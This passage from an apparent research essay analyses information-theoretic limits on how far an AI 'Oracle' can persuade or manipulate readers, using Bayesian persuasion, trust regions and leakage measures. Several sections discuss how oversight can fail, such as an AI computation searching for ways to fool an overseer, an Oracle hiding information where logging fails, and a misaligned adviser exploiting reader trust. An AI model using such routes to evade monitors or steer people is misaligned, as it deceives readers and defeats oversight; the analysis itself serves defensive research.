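Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof. Consider all the cases in which the controller takes a particular action, c. Within those cases, it does no better than a blind controller that always takes action c, so

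H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_blind.

Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind. Since H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), the theorem follows. The cases in which the controller chooses c may have quite a different distribution from the system as a whole, so ΔH_blind has to be the best blind result from any starting distribution, not just the actual one.

For example, suppose a reader is equally likely to be inclined for or against taking out a loan, and the Oracle can either leave that inclination alone or talk them into the opposite. If the Oracle knows nothing about the inclination, half of readers will borrow whatever it does. If it knows the inclination for certain, it can get every reader to borrow. If it has a clue that is right 80% of the time, it can get 80% of readers to borrow. The entropy of the readers' decisions then falls from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, and the reduction of 0.278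 bits equals the information the clue gave the Oracle about the inclination.

This is encouraging only because the Oracle's actions in the example are so limited. If the Oracle also had an argument that persuades everyone to borrow, ΔH_blind would be one bit and it wouldn't need to observe anything. Touchette and Lloyd compare blind control to a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. Entropy also doesn't measure the direction of steering, since a reader who always refuses a loan is as predictable as one who always accepts.

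John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, made a similar-sounding conjecture that observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimization. He measured optimization in the same way as the capacity of a channel. The system receives a randomly chosen goal and acts, and the measure is how many bits the outcome reveals about the goal. This number shows how finely the system can choose between outcomes.

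The conjecture is false. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits, but only for a sender who supplies the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess gets through once in about 10¹⁵ attempts, so they transmit roughly a billionth of a bit per attempt on average. A sender who has seen the password can transmit the full million, so observing 50 bits lets them send about a million more.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because the two results measure different things. Wentworth's measure counts how many different goals a system can reach. A controller that always forces the same outcome may remove a great deal of entropy, but it scores zero because the outcome reveals nothing about its goal. The baselines also differ. Wentworth compares a sender who knows the password with one who doesn't, on the same channel. Touchette and Lloyd allow the blind controller any starting distribution,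 including one in which the password is always the same. In that case, a blind controller can open the lock every time and replace a million random bits with a fixed message. The million bits are already in ΔH_blind, so the theorem still holds but gives almost no information about how much knowing the password helps.

Some readers have something like a password. A man who ignores every appeal for money may listen to a long one if it includes the nickname that only his family uses. The nickname helps an Oracle far more than its length in bits would suggest. But knowing only part of a password helps very little, since a sender who knows 40 bits of a 50-bit password still succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts.

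Another limit covers readers with and without passwords, because it applies to the probability of success. Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that observing Y improves any inference about S by at most

2√2 × L × √I(S;Y),

where L is the largest possible size of the cost of a wrong inference and I(S;Y) is in natural units (bits multiplied by 0.693). The proof also works if the Oracle is choosing a sales pitch instead of making a guess. For the question about loans, the formula says that tailoring can raise the pitch's chance of success by at most 62 percentage points over the best untailored pitch. A slightly tighter version of the proof halves this to 31, and the true figure, if a pitch works only when it matches the trait, is 30.

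This limit is the best mathematical support for keeping the Oracle ignorant of its reader. It holds for every possible tailored answer, provided the answer depends on the reader only through what they sent. But the limit scales with the square root of the leakage, so reducing the leakage a hundredfold reduces the limit only tenfold, to about 3 points. Even in its tighter form, the limit becomes useless once more than 2.9 bits leak. It also covers only the gain from tailoring, which trials of personalised persuasion try to measure, and not the effect of a pitch that works on most people.

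### Finding out by thinking

An AI doesn't have to be told something in order to know it. From a reader's spelling and the hours at which they write, it might work out their country and their job. A proposal called throttling logical information tries to limit what an AI can discover in this way. It imagines an AI that submits plans to a person for approval:

1. The AI asks an overseer for permission to run a computation.
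2. The overseer, which predicts at least as well as the AI, estimates how much the result would help in predicting the person's responses.
3. If it would help too much, the overseer refuses. Otherwise the computation runs, and the AI can use the result.

The argument is that if the AI knew enough to find a manipulative plan, the overseer could use the same results to predict the person well. But the overseer has refused every computation that would have made such predictions possible. The researcher who worked out the scheme eventually listed many ways it fails, some of which could also defeat any other attempt to keep an AI ignorant.

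**Thinking can replace data.** An AI with enough computing power might need only a short conversation with a programmer to build an accurate model of them. The best reply to this objection is the data-processing inequality, which covers thinking like any other processing. If a reader sends the Oracle a long diary encrypted with a 128-bit key, all but 128 bits of the diary count as disclosed immediately under mutual information, even if the Oracle takes a century to break the cipher. A limit on mutual information therefore holds however hard the Oracle thinks. But the reader has to count everything the Oracle could ever infer, including by combining their messages with its training data. The reply also doesn't cover weaknesses that all readers share, since these were never secret.

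This problem is worse for the throttling scheme, because one of the computations could be an intelligent program that searches for ways to fool the overseer. A reader who limits the data instead can reword questions with a simple program on their own computer, and the Oracle does not control what that program runs.

When the overseer refuses a computation, the AI learns that the result would have told it something about people. Database designers have the same problem. In an example from Shmatikov's *Query Auditing*, a database holds three secret numbers, and an auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number and is refused. The answer would reveal one of the numbers only if all three were equal, so the user now knows that each of them is 5.

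The solution is a "simulatable" auditor, one that decides whether to answer using only the questions and the answers already given, not the secret data. The user could predict every refusal and so learns nothing from it. In the example, the auditor would refuse to give the largest number whatever the three numbers were, because they might all be equal. But it also refuses many harmless questions. If each secret is a yes or a no, every secret in a group might be a yes, and the total number of yeses would then reveal them all. A strict auditor would therefore have to refuse every total. Shmatikov mentions adding random noise to the answers as an alternative.

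Simulatable auditing works well for a store of facts about readers, because a program that decides whether to pass on someone's age can follow a fixed rule that the Oracle already knows. Such auditing is much harder to apply to the overseer of an AI's thoughts. The AI would have to predict the overseer's refusals, but the scheme relies on an overseer that predicts better than the AI does.

A rule against learning about people would rule out most of what we want from an Oracle. For example, an AI searching for a cancer treatment people would accept has to learn what people accept. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests giving the AI tasks that people have fully specified in advance, such as proving a theorem, but concedes that it isn't obvious how to use such results to bring about a better future. Even tasks like these contain some information about the people who set them.

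A better reply is to protect only the information that distinguishes one reader from another. A bus timetable is useful to everybody, and an Oracle can supply it without knowing who asked. The privacy funnel handles questions that give away part of the trait. But some answers depend on the trait itself. A doctor needs to know how well a patient's kidneys work before choosing the dose of some drugs, and an Oracle would too. Here S and X are the same, so every bit that makes the answer more useful also leaks a bit about the trait.

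The limit can also fail if it protects the wrong thing. Suppose the person who approves the AI's plans replies either "yes" or "no" with an explanation. The AI could become much better at predicting whether the reply will be yes while becoming less certain about the wording of the explanations. The total entropy of the reply would stay the same, so an overseer who monitored only the total would see no change.

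An AI may not need a model of its readers to steer them. A program that tested thousands of sentences on a shop's website and kept the ones that sold the most laptops could settle on a warning about low stock without representing anyone's fears. To keep the program from learning which sentences work, the shop would have to hide its sales figures from it.

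## The case that limits on information do not limit persuasion

The proposals so far would limit what an Oracle can say, what it can hide from an auditor, or what it knows about its reader. Sceptics reply that a persuader can still be effective under all three limits. They use an example from economics in which nobody lies, the persuader's methods are public, and the listener reasons perfectly.

### The prosecutor and the judge

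*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The judge considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge sees what he has chosen, and the law requires him to report the full result.

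If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best plan is an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" result. Exactly half of these 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

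He can't do better, because a rational judge's beliefs have to average out to what she believed at the start:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction that rational updating imposes, so any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior can be produced by some investigation. Since the prior is 0.3 and the judge convicts only when her belief in guilt is 0.5 or above, she can convict at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of defendants. The plan reaches this limit because the judge is certain of innocence whenever she acquits, and her belief in guilt is exactly 0.5 whenever she convicts.

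To find how much the judge learns, compare her uncertainty before and after the report. Before it, the entropy is h(0.3) = 0.881 bits. Afterward, she is completely uncertain about 60% of defendants and completely certain about the rest, so the report carries

h(0.3) − [0.6 × h(0.5) + 0.4 × h(0)] = 0.881 − 0.6 = 0.281 bits.

Full disclosure leaves the judge with no uncertainty, so it gives her all 0.881 bits. That is three times as much information as the prosecutor's plan gives her, yet it leads to half as many convictions. If full disclosure is the default answer, the prosecutor steers the judge by telling her less. A limit of 0.3 bits per case would allow his plan but not full disclosure.

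The 0.281 bits of information the judge receives do not make her verdicts more accurate. Under the prosecutor's plan, she reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

An Oracle could do the same with the laptop buyer. Suppose the more expensive model suits 30% of readers, and readers buy it if it is at least as likely as not to suit them. An Oracle that recommends it to everyone it suits and to three sevenths of the others will sell it to 60% of readers. It can do this even with a published policy and a complete log of its answers, and it needs to know no more about readers than honest advice requires. Restricting it to "yes" or "no" doesn't help either. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can achieve as much by recommending an action as by giving a complicated report.

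Supporters of secrecy limits can fairly reply that the limits were only supposed to catch manipulative influence, and that the prosecutor's steering isn't manipulative because the judge already knows how the prosecutor influences her and convicts anyway. But real readers rarely know how an adviser selects what to tell them, which makes them easier to steer. A judge who took every report at face value would convict everyone if the report always came back "guilty", even though such a report carries zero bits about guilt.

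The example also depends on the judge having to choose between two actions. The prosecutor gains because he can lower her belief about some defendants from 30% to zero without losing any convictions, since she would have acquitted them anyway. If she instead set sentences in proportion to the probability of guilt, and he wanted the longest total sentence, no investigation would help him, because the average sentence would be the same whatever she learned.

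### Whether the persuader has to keep his word

The model assumes that the prosecutor can't hide a result he dislikes. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this assumption strong, but give cases that come close to it, such as drug trials that companies have to register in advance and schools that fix a grading policy. They also show that a persuader gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same listener. So even a prosecutor who could hide results couldn't get a rational judge to convict more than 60% of defendants.

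Later papers examine how close the prosecutor can come to this ceiling if he can conceal test results. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs several tests in private and discloses only the most favourable result. Under some conditions, they still do as well as the honest prosecutor, because each test is designed to favour them less often than his single test would, so that the best of several favours them exactly as often. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that the sender can fall short of the ceiling only if it is higher than the payoff from full disclosure and the receiver is unsure how many more tests the sender could run. The prosecutor's plan does give him more than full disclosure would, so his success would depend on whether the judge knows how many more tests he could run.

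An AI that answers many people according to a fixed policy is in roughly the same position as the school. People can learn how reliable its recommendations are by counting how often they turn out to be right.

### Persuasion with very few bits

Most models of persuasion put no limit on how much the sender can communicate, as *Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design* (2026) points out. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, add one. Their sender tries to influence n separate decisions of the same kind and can use a channel k times, which gives c = (k/n) × C bits per decision, where C is the channel's capacity. Let μ be the receiver's prior belief, and suppose that with probability λₘ the receiver ends up with belief νₘ. The sender's average payoff is then at most

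V(μ, c) = max Σ λₘ u(νₘ), subject to Σ λₘ νₘ = μ and H(μ) − Σ λₘ H(νₘ) ≤ c,

where u(ν) is what the sender gets when the receiver acts on belief ν. The first condition is the averaging rule from the prosecutor example. Under the second, the average drop in entropy may not exceed the capacity available. This follows from the data-processing inequality.

Suppose the prosecutor has only 0.1 bits per case. Let λ be the share of defendants the judge convicts and q the probability of guilt among the rest. The prosecutor has no reason to raise her belief above 0.5, so the two conditions become

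0.5λ + (1 − λ)q = 0.3 and λ + (1 − λ)h(q) = 0.881 − 0.1 = 0.781.

The solution is λ = 0.42 and q = 0.155. As a check, 0.21 + 0.58 × 0.155 = 0.30, and 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.622 = 0.781. With about a third of the bits in his best plan, the prosecutor still wins 70% as many convictions. The same equations, solved for other budgets, give the following results:

| What the prosecutor reports | Bits per case | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
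|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| The best selection with 0.01 bits | 0.01 | 7% | 70% |
| The best selection with 0.057 bits | 0.057 | 30% | 70% |
| The best selection with 0.1 bits | 0.1 | 42% | 70% |
| The best selection with no limit | 0.281 | 60% | 70% |
| Everything | 0.881 | 30% | 100% |

With 0.057 bits per case, the prosecutor wins as many convictions as he would with full disclosure, using less than a fifteenth of the information. An honest adviser gains much less from a narrow channel. With 0.1 bits per case, the adviser could raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to about 77%.

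It may seem odd that anyone could send a tenth of a bit. Over 1,000 cases, though, the prosecutor has 100 bits, or about thirteen characters of plain text. Ignoring small safety margins, he could use them as follows:

1. He and the judge draw up 2¹⁰⁰ random lists, each naming 420 of the 1,000 defendants.
2. He finds out who is guilty. A typical list names about 126 guilty people, but with so many lists he can expect to find one that names 210.
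3. He sends the number of that list.
4. The judge convicts everyone on it, because each of them is as likely as not to be guilty.

This requires many independent cases with the same odds, and a prosecutor who knows the truth about all of them before he sends anything. He must also commit to his method, and the judge must know that method and wait for the whole message before deciding. Le Treust and Tomala's upper limit holds for any number of cases, but the prosecutor is sure to get close to it only as the number grows.

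In a single case, the same capacity may not be enough to change the decision. A yes/no channel with a capacity of 0.1 bits gets the message wrong 31.6% of the time. One message can raise the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt to at most 48%, so she never convicts. Le Treust and Tomala give a similar example, in which a firm seeks funding from an investor who must be 87.5% sure of a project, and the channel garbles a quarter of the messages. One message can make the investor at most 75% sure, so the firm gets no money for a single project, but over many projects it can win funding for 29.8% of them.

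In a single case, noise protects the judge more than the shortness of the message does. One clear "guilty" or "innocent" has a capacity of one bit, more than the 0.281 the prosecutor needs. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) studies this situation, in which the sender has few messages but each can be perfectly precise. A limit well below one bit per decision therefore matters mainly for an adviser who handles many decisions together, such as an Oracle that sorts a thousand loan applications. Le Treust and Tomala extend their result to mixtures of different decisions that share a single limit, so such an Oracle could use its bits where they have the most influence.

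The theorem also weakens the sceptics' case, because it does limit persuasion. With c bits per case, the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt moves on average by at most ½√(2 ln 2 × c). At 0.1 bits, that limit is 19 percentage points, and the prosecutor's plan moves the estimate by 17. At 0.001 bits, the limit is 2 points and the prosecutor wins less than 1% of cases. A small enough budget therefore keeps a rational reader safe, but it would also rule out nearly all useful advice.

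Leaks of private data raise a similar problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) concludes that a small bound on leakage does not necessarily imply a small bound on harm, although some measures of leakage do bound what anyone can expect to gain from a leak.

### Asking for stronger evidence

Even with unlimited bits, the prosecutor can't win convictions more than 60% of the time, because of the judge's standard of proof. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) generalizes this kind of limit. The reader faces n yes/no choices and wants to get them right, while the sender wants as many yeses as possible. A reader who understands how the sender selects what to recommend will follow a recommendation to say yes only if it is right at least half the time. The sender therefore can't get a yes more than twice as often as yes is the right answer.

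The paper also proves that

R + S ≤ n + P,

where R is the expected number of right choices, S the expected number of yeses, and P the expected number of questions to which yes is the right answer. For one defendant, the limit is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Full disclosure reaches it with R = 1 and S = 0.3, and the prosecutor's plan reaches it with R = 0.7 and S = 0.6. Each conviction he gains over full disclosure costs the judge one correct verdict.

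A stricter judge is harder to steer. If she convicts only when she is 95% sure, the prosecutor can win at most 0.3/0.95 = 31.6% of cases, barely more than under full disclosure. To win that many, he has to give her 0.791 bits per case, because she would not convict on anything vaguer. Her standard therefore forces him to be informative, which no limit on his bits could do.

This protection assumes that the reader knows the base rate and how the adviser selects evidence, and updates correctly on both. It can also lead readers to reject useful options. For example, a reader who demands 95% certainty before taking a medicine will turn down many that would probably have helped.

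### Trust regions

Readers of an Oracle's answers usually don't know how it selects them. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) look for a rule for acting on advice that works without this knowledge. In their model, an adviser reports a probability for each possible state of the world. With a known probability α, the adviser is aligned and reports honestly. Otherwise, the adviser may report anything. The reader also has some evidence of their own, and wants the highest average payoff they can guarantee whatever a misaligned adviser reports.

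They prove that every optimal rule amounts to choosing a set of beliefs, the trust region, and doing the following:

- If the reported belief is inside the region, the reader treats it as honest and combines it with their own evidence.
- If it is outside, the reader replaces it with the closest belief in the region and carries on as before.

"Closest" means the belief that would lead to the smallest loss if the reader acted on it and the report were true. With only two possible states, the region is an interval around the prior, and the reader replaces anything more extreme with the nearest endpoint.

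In Dworczak and Smolin's example, a doctor has to decide whether to order further tests for a patient who is equally likely to be sick or healthy. An AI reads the x-ray and the doctor interviews the patient. Each could come away with any probability of sickness from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If α is at most one half, the doctor should ignore the AI. Above that, the trust region runs from t to 1 − t, where

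t = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α.

If α = 0.75, this gives t = (0.791 − 0.25)/1.5 = 0.36, so the doctor trusts reports between 36% and 64%. Suppose the AI reports a 2% chance that the patient is sick. The doctor treats this as 36%, and orders the tests if the interview alone suggests a probability of at least 64%. If she had used the reported 2%, the interview would have had to suggest at least 98%.

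The interval ends at 36% because that is what a low report is worth when a misaligned AI does its worst, which means giving low reports for the patients who are more likely to be sick. An honest AI reports less than 36% for 36% of patients, whose true probability of sickness averages 18%. A misaligned AI gives low reports for half of patients, and their probability averages 75%. Weighting the two by 0.75 and 0.25 gives

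(0.75 × 0.36 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.36.

The rule also limits steering. If the interview suggests more than 64%, no report can stop the doctor from ordering tests, and if it suggests less than 36%, no report can make her order them. The AI can therefore change her decision for at most 28% of patients, however clever it is. The figures for other values of α follow from the same formula:

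| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor trusts | Patients for whom the AI can change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 0% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 28% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 52% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 84% |

The judge in the earlier example would get less from this approach, because she has only two actions and no evidence of her own. Dworczak and Smolin show that such a reader should generally trust every report or none. If the judge follows an adviser who knows the truth, she can be sure of being right only when the adviser is aligned, which is a fraction α of the time. She would be right 70% of the time if she acquitted everyone, so she should follow the adviser only if α is above 0.7.

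With more possible states, it can make sense to follow an adviser who is probably misaligned. In the earlier example of the treasure and the hundred doors, following an adviser who knows the right door beats guessing as long as α exceeds 1%. A known liar reveals the right door when there are only two, but rules out only the named door when there are a hundred.

The reader in this theory needs to know α and how informative an honest adviser would be, but not what a misaligned adviser wants. For an Oracle, α would have to measure how confident we are in the system, not how many of its answers are honest. If the Oracle turned out to be misaligned, it could exploit the trust region with every patient.

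The theory also assumes that the adviser's words affect the reader only through the reported probability. A doctor who reads a page of the AI's argument may start to remember the interview differently, and the rule does not limit her own belief. Dworczak and Smolin cite a mammography study in which wrong suggestions from an AI made even experienced radiologists less accurate. They suggest building the rule into the software between the AI and the user, which would at least remove the need for self-discipline.

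### Extracting the truth from a strategic adviser

In the prosecutor example, the persuader chooses a method first and the judge responds. Anuj Vora and Ankur Kulkarni reverse the order. The reader first announces how they will interpret each message, and the adviser then sends the message that leads to the interpretation the adviser prefers.

An example from Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, uses three abstract symbols, but it fits a mechanic inspecting a car, which may have no fault, a minor fault or a major one. The mechanic's payoffs are as follows:

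| The truth | Customer believes "no fault" | Customer believes "minor" | Customer believes "major" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Minor fault | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Major fault | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the customer believes whatever the mechanic says, the mechanic will invent a minor fault when there is none, and may call a minor fault major. In the worst case, the customer learns the truth only about cars with major faults. Now suppose the customer announces that they will treat "minor" as "major". A mechanic with a sound car can no longer sell a minor repair, and would rather admit that nothing is wrong than claim a major fault. The customer now learns the truth about sound cars too, but always mistakes a minor fault for a major one.

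Vora and Kulkarni show that the reader's best strategy is always to commit to believing only some messages, chosen so that the adviser never gains by passing off one of them as another. Believing more messages gives the adviser more lies to choose from. With a noisy channel and no tolerance for errors, the rate at which the reader can recover the truth is the smaller of two numbers, one that depends on the channel and one on the adviser's incentives. Once the first number exceeds the second, improving the channel doesn't raise that rate.

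In Vora and Kulkarni (2023), in *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, the reader accepts a small fraction of errors over a long series of yes/no questions. The reader can then recover the truth if and only if

U(0,1) + U(1,0) < 0,

where U(i,j) is what the adviser gains if the reader believes i when the truth is j. The boy who cried wolf gains something from a false alarm and loses something if the villagers ignore a real wolf, so the condition is that he loses more than he gains. The villagers can then announce that they will answer only as many alarms a year as there are usually wolves. Every false alarm now costs him a true one, and he saves them for wolves.

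The prosecutor fails this test. He gains 1 if the judge convicts an innocent defendant and loses 1 if she acquits a guilty one, so the sum is zero. Suppose the judge announces that she will convict exactly 300 defendants out of 1,000 and asks him to name them. Replacing a guilty person on the list with an innocent one makes no difference to him, so he has no reason to avoid naming innocent people. The same is true of any adviser who cares only about what the reader does, because their gain from one kind of error equals their loss from the other. An Oracle that aims to sell laptops, whether or not they suit the buyer, is one example.

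Even with a more scrupulous prosecutor, the judge can recover the truth only if the channel carries at least 0.881 bits per case, the entropy of the facts. A limit of 0.1 bits would make that impossible, but a prosecutor who selects his evidence could still win convictions in up to 42% of cases.

Vora and Kulkarni's reader has to know what the adviser wants, which is what people are least sure of with an Oracle. The reader also has to announce a rule in advance and keep to it even when it is plainly wrong. In a year with twice as many wolves as usual, the villagers would have to ignore half the true alarms.

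## Which measure of leakage supports a guarantee

The prosecutor's best plan gives the judge 0.281 bits per case. This figure is mutual information, which is an average, so a low value doesn't rule out a small chance of serious harm. Whether a limit in bits protects anyone therefore depends on which measure of leakage it uses.

### Weak, strong and semantic secrecy

Wyner required that the leakage per use of the channel go to zero, a condition information theorists now call weak secrecy. The total leakage can still grow without limit. A code that leaks √n bits over n uses meets the definition, because √n/n goes to zero as n grows. Over a million uses, this code leaks only 0.001 bits per use, but the total is 1,000 bits, enough for seven 128-bit encryption keys.

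Strong secrecy requires the total, I(W;Zⁿ), to go to zero. Both definitions assume that every message is equally likely. This is reasonable for a random encryption key, but Boche and colleagues point out that it is not reasonable for votes and other structured data. Suppose a code has 2¹⁰⁰ messages and conceals all perfectly except two, "yes" and "no", which anyone can read. A sender who picks a message at random will almost never pick either one, so the leakage is about 10⁻²⁸ bits. But if the sender is a patient answering a doctor's yes/no question, the eavesdropper learns the answer every time.

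Semantic secrecy rules this out by requiring the leakage to vanish for every distribution of messages:

max I(W;Zⁿ) → 0, taken over all p(w).

An equivalent definition is a game. An opponent picks any two messages, the sender transmits one of them, chosen by coin toss, and the eavesdropper guesses which it was. The code is secure if the eavesdropper is right barely more than half the time. Yang and colleagues relate this game to guessing any fact about the message. Let DS be the largest total variation distance between the signals that any two messages produce, and let SS be the most that the signal can add to the eavesdropper's probability of guessing such a fact correctly. Then SS ≤ DS ≤ 2 × SS, so limiting either one also limits the other. In the example, the signals for "yes" and "no" are at distance 1, the largest possible.

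This last definition is necessary when someone chooses the messages rather than drawing them at random, which is true of both an Oracle's answers and a reader's questions. The editor model already relies on this definition because its bound has to hold for every pair of answers.

To repair the flawed code, the sender can sort the 2¹⁰⁰ messages at random into 2⁸⁰ groups of 2²⁰, let each group stand for one new message, and transmit a random member of the group. The group that contains the old "yes" is then revealed only when the sender happens to pick that member, about once in a million transmissions of the group. The repair uses 20 of the 100 bits, but in a long enough code the fraction lost is negligible.

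This helps to explain why the stricter definition often leaves the capacity unchanged. Boche and colleagues prove that the strong and semantic secrecy capacities are equal for Wyner's channel and for every arbitrarily varying wiretap channel. Under a mild technical condition, they are also equal in more general systems, where the jammer who picks the states may have far more options. The number of options must grow more slowly than a double exponential such as 2^(2^(an)), where a is a positive constant, for this proof to apply.

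Beyond that point the two capacities can differ. In the paper's counterexample, the strong secrecy capacity is positive but the semantic secrecy capacity is zero. The jammer has as many options as there are ways to choose 2^(an) items from 2ⁿ. With a = ½ and n = 10, that is about 5 × 10⁶⁰ options, whereas a jammer choosing a sequence of ten states, with two possible states each time, has only 1,024. The gap between the capacities is at most the limit of (1/n) log₂ log₂ N as n grows, where N is the number of options. In the counterexample this limit is a.

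These results are about the best codes. A particular code with strong secrecy may still expose a few messages, so an editor or reader who wants secrecy should require semantic secrecy. An auditor worried about hidden messages should calculate the ceiling with the weak definition, because that ceiling also applies under stricter definitions.

### Two programs that leak almost the same amount

Most useful systems have to leak something. Even a program that rejects a wrong password reveals what the password is not. We then need to know what a given number of bits allows an observer to do. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, shows with a pair of programs how badly mutual information can answer this. Each program reads a secret number and prints something public. If the secret is a 128-bit key and every key is equally likely, the programs work as follows:

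- The first prints the whole key if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1.
- The second prints the last 17 bits of the key.

The second program leaks slightly more mutual information than the first, 17 bits compared with 16.169. But someone who sees the first program's output learns the entire key one time in eight. The second program's output leaves 111 bits of the key unknown, so a guess is right about once in 2.6 × 10³³ attempts.

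Nearly all of the first program's leakage comes from a one-in-eight chance of revealing 128 bits, which averages 16 bits. Mutual information gives this the same weight as a certain loss of 16 bits. The other 0.169 bits come mostly from the other seven cases in eight, which reveal that the key is not a multiple of 8.

Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, turns the remaining uncertainty into a bound on how often the observer can guess correctly. For these programs, the bound is 13% of the time after the first and 14% after the second. It is close to the actual success rate for the first program, so nobody can strengthen the inequality much, but it is useless for the second. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) gives a reason for the mismatch, which is that mutual information suits the limit of many uses of a channel, whereas an attacker usually sees only one output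 or a few.

The auditor's ceiling has the same weakness. Suppose the auditor's log is complete except that recording fails at random in one conversation in 20,000. If an answer carries up to 1,000 bits, the ceiling on hidden information averages only 0.05 bits per conversation, but the Oracle can still hide all 1,000 bits in a conversation where the recording fails.

### Guesses and gains

Smith's alternative starts from the attack. The vulnerability of a secret, V(X), is the probability of its most likely value, and so the chance that the best single guess is right. For someone who has seen Y, the average chance is

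V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x|y),

where the maximum is over x. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

log₂ [V(X|Y)/V(X)].

For the first program, the chance of a correct guess rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to just over 1/8, so the leakage is 125 bits. The second program leaks 17 bits. The measure allows the attacker only one guess, but m guesses succeed with at most m times the probability of the best single guess, so a tiny vulnerability stays small for any practical number of tries.

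However, min-entropy leakage covers only the goal of guessing the whole secret. The judge decides 70% of cases correctly with or without the prosecutor's report, so the report's min-entropy leakage is zero, even though it raises the conviction rate from zero to 60%.

To cover other goals, researchers use a gain function, g(w,x), which gives the observer's payoff from choosing w when the truth is x. The choice w might be a guess at part of the secret, a list of several guesses, or a sales pitch. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, define the observer's best expected gain as

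V_g(X) = max Σ p(x) g(w,x), taken over all w.

The g-leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing Y raises the maximum expected gain under the gain function g. If g is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, g-leakage reduces to min-entropy leakage.

Nobody can list everything that an observer might want. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Y can raise the probability of guessing anything related to X. This includes facts that X reflects only imperfectly, such as a password that affects the timing of someone's keystrokes. They prove that it has a simple formula:

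L = log₂ Σ max p(y|x),

where the sum is over the outputs y and the maximum is over every x that can occur. The formula doesn't depend on how likely each x is or on what the observer wants.

Researchers in computer security had reached the same number by another route. They call it min-capacity, the largest min-entropy leakage over all starting distributions. Their "Miracle Theorem", as Alvim and colleagues restate it, makes min-capacity an upper limit on g-leakage. If the min-capacity is L bits, then for every starting distribution and every gain function that is never negative,

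V_g(X|Y) ≤ 2^L × V_g(X),

where V_g(X|Y) is the best expected gain after seeing Y. The proof is short:

1. An observer who chooses w whenever the output is y earns Σ p(x) p(y|x) g(w,x) from that output, where the sum is over x.
2. Replacing every p(y|x) in this sum with the largest one for that output cannot lower the total, because g is never negative.
3. What remains is that largest probability times Σ p(x) g(w,x), which is at most V_g(X).
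4. Adding up over all the outputs multiplies V_g(X) by Σ max p(y|x), which is 2^L.

*Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) notes that some goal and starting distribution always reach the limit, so no smaller factor would be safe in general.

When the reader asks a financial Oracle about loans or savings, the question matches the reader's trait 80% of the time. The sum is therefore 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and the maximal leakage is 0.678 bits, compared with 0.278 bits of mutual information. The Oracle's chance of guessing the trait correctly rises from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, equal to the sum.

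The choice of measure also affects how the reader's two ways of blurring the question compare. Under mutual information, sending the wrong question 10% of the time leaks only slightly more than staying silent 47% of the time. Under maximal leakage, sending the wrong question leaks 0.566 bits and lets the Oracle guess the trait correctly 74% of the time, while staying silent leaks 0.399 bits and lets it guess correctly 66% of the time. Issa and colleagues also find that merging inputs into coarser categories generally does better under maximal leakage than adding independent noise, which favours vaguer questions over false ones.

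Issa and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the observer decides what to guess only after seeing the output, makes several guesses, or needs only an approximate answer. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2024) extends it to observers whose gain is some function of their probability of guessing correctly. Alvim and colleagues prove a similar limit for secrets that never enter the channel but are correlated in any way with something that does. A reader who limits the maximal leakage of their questions therefore also limits what the Oracle can infer about facts they never mentioned.

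Armstrong's limit on short lists is a special case of the theorem. If an Oracle has N allowed answers, the sum has N terms, each at most 1, so the maximal leakage is at most log₂ N bits. The theorem then gives his limit on Eve's chance of guessing the key, and extends it to any other non-negative gain.

The theorem is less help against a persuader like the prosecutor. His report can multiply the judge's gains by at most 11/7. For his own payoff, the theorem limits his chance of a conviction to 11/7 times his chance under the fixed action that suits him best, which is for her to convict everyone. That chance is already 1, so the limit is 11/7 and rules out nothing. The limit would be informative for an Oracle with a goal that no fixed action by the reader is likely to serve, such as getting the reader to enter one particular ten-digit number.

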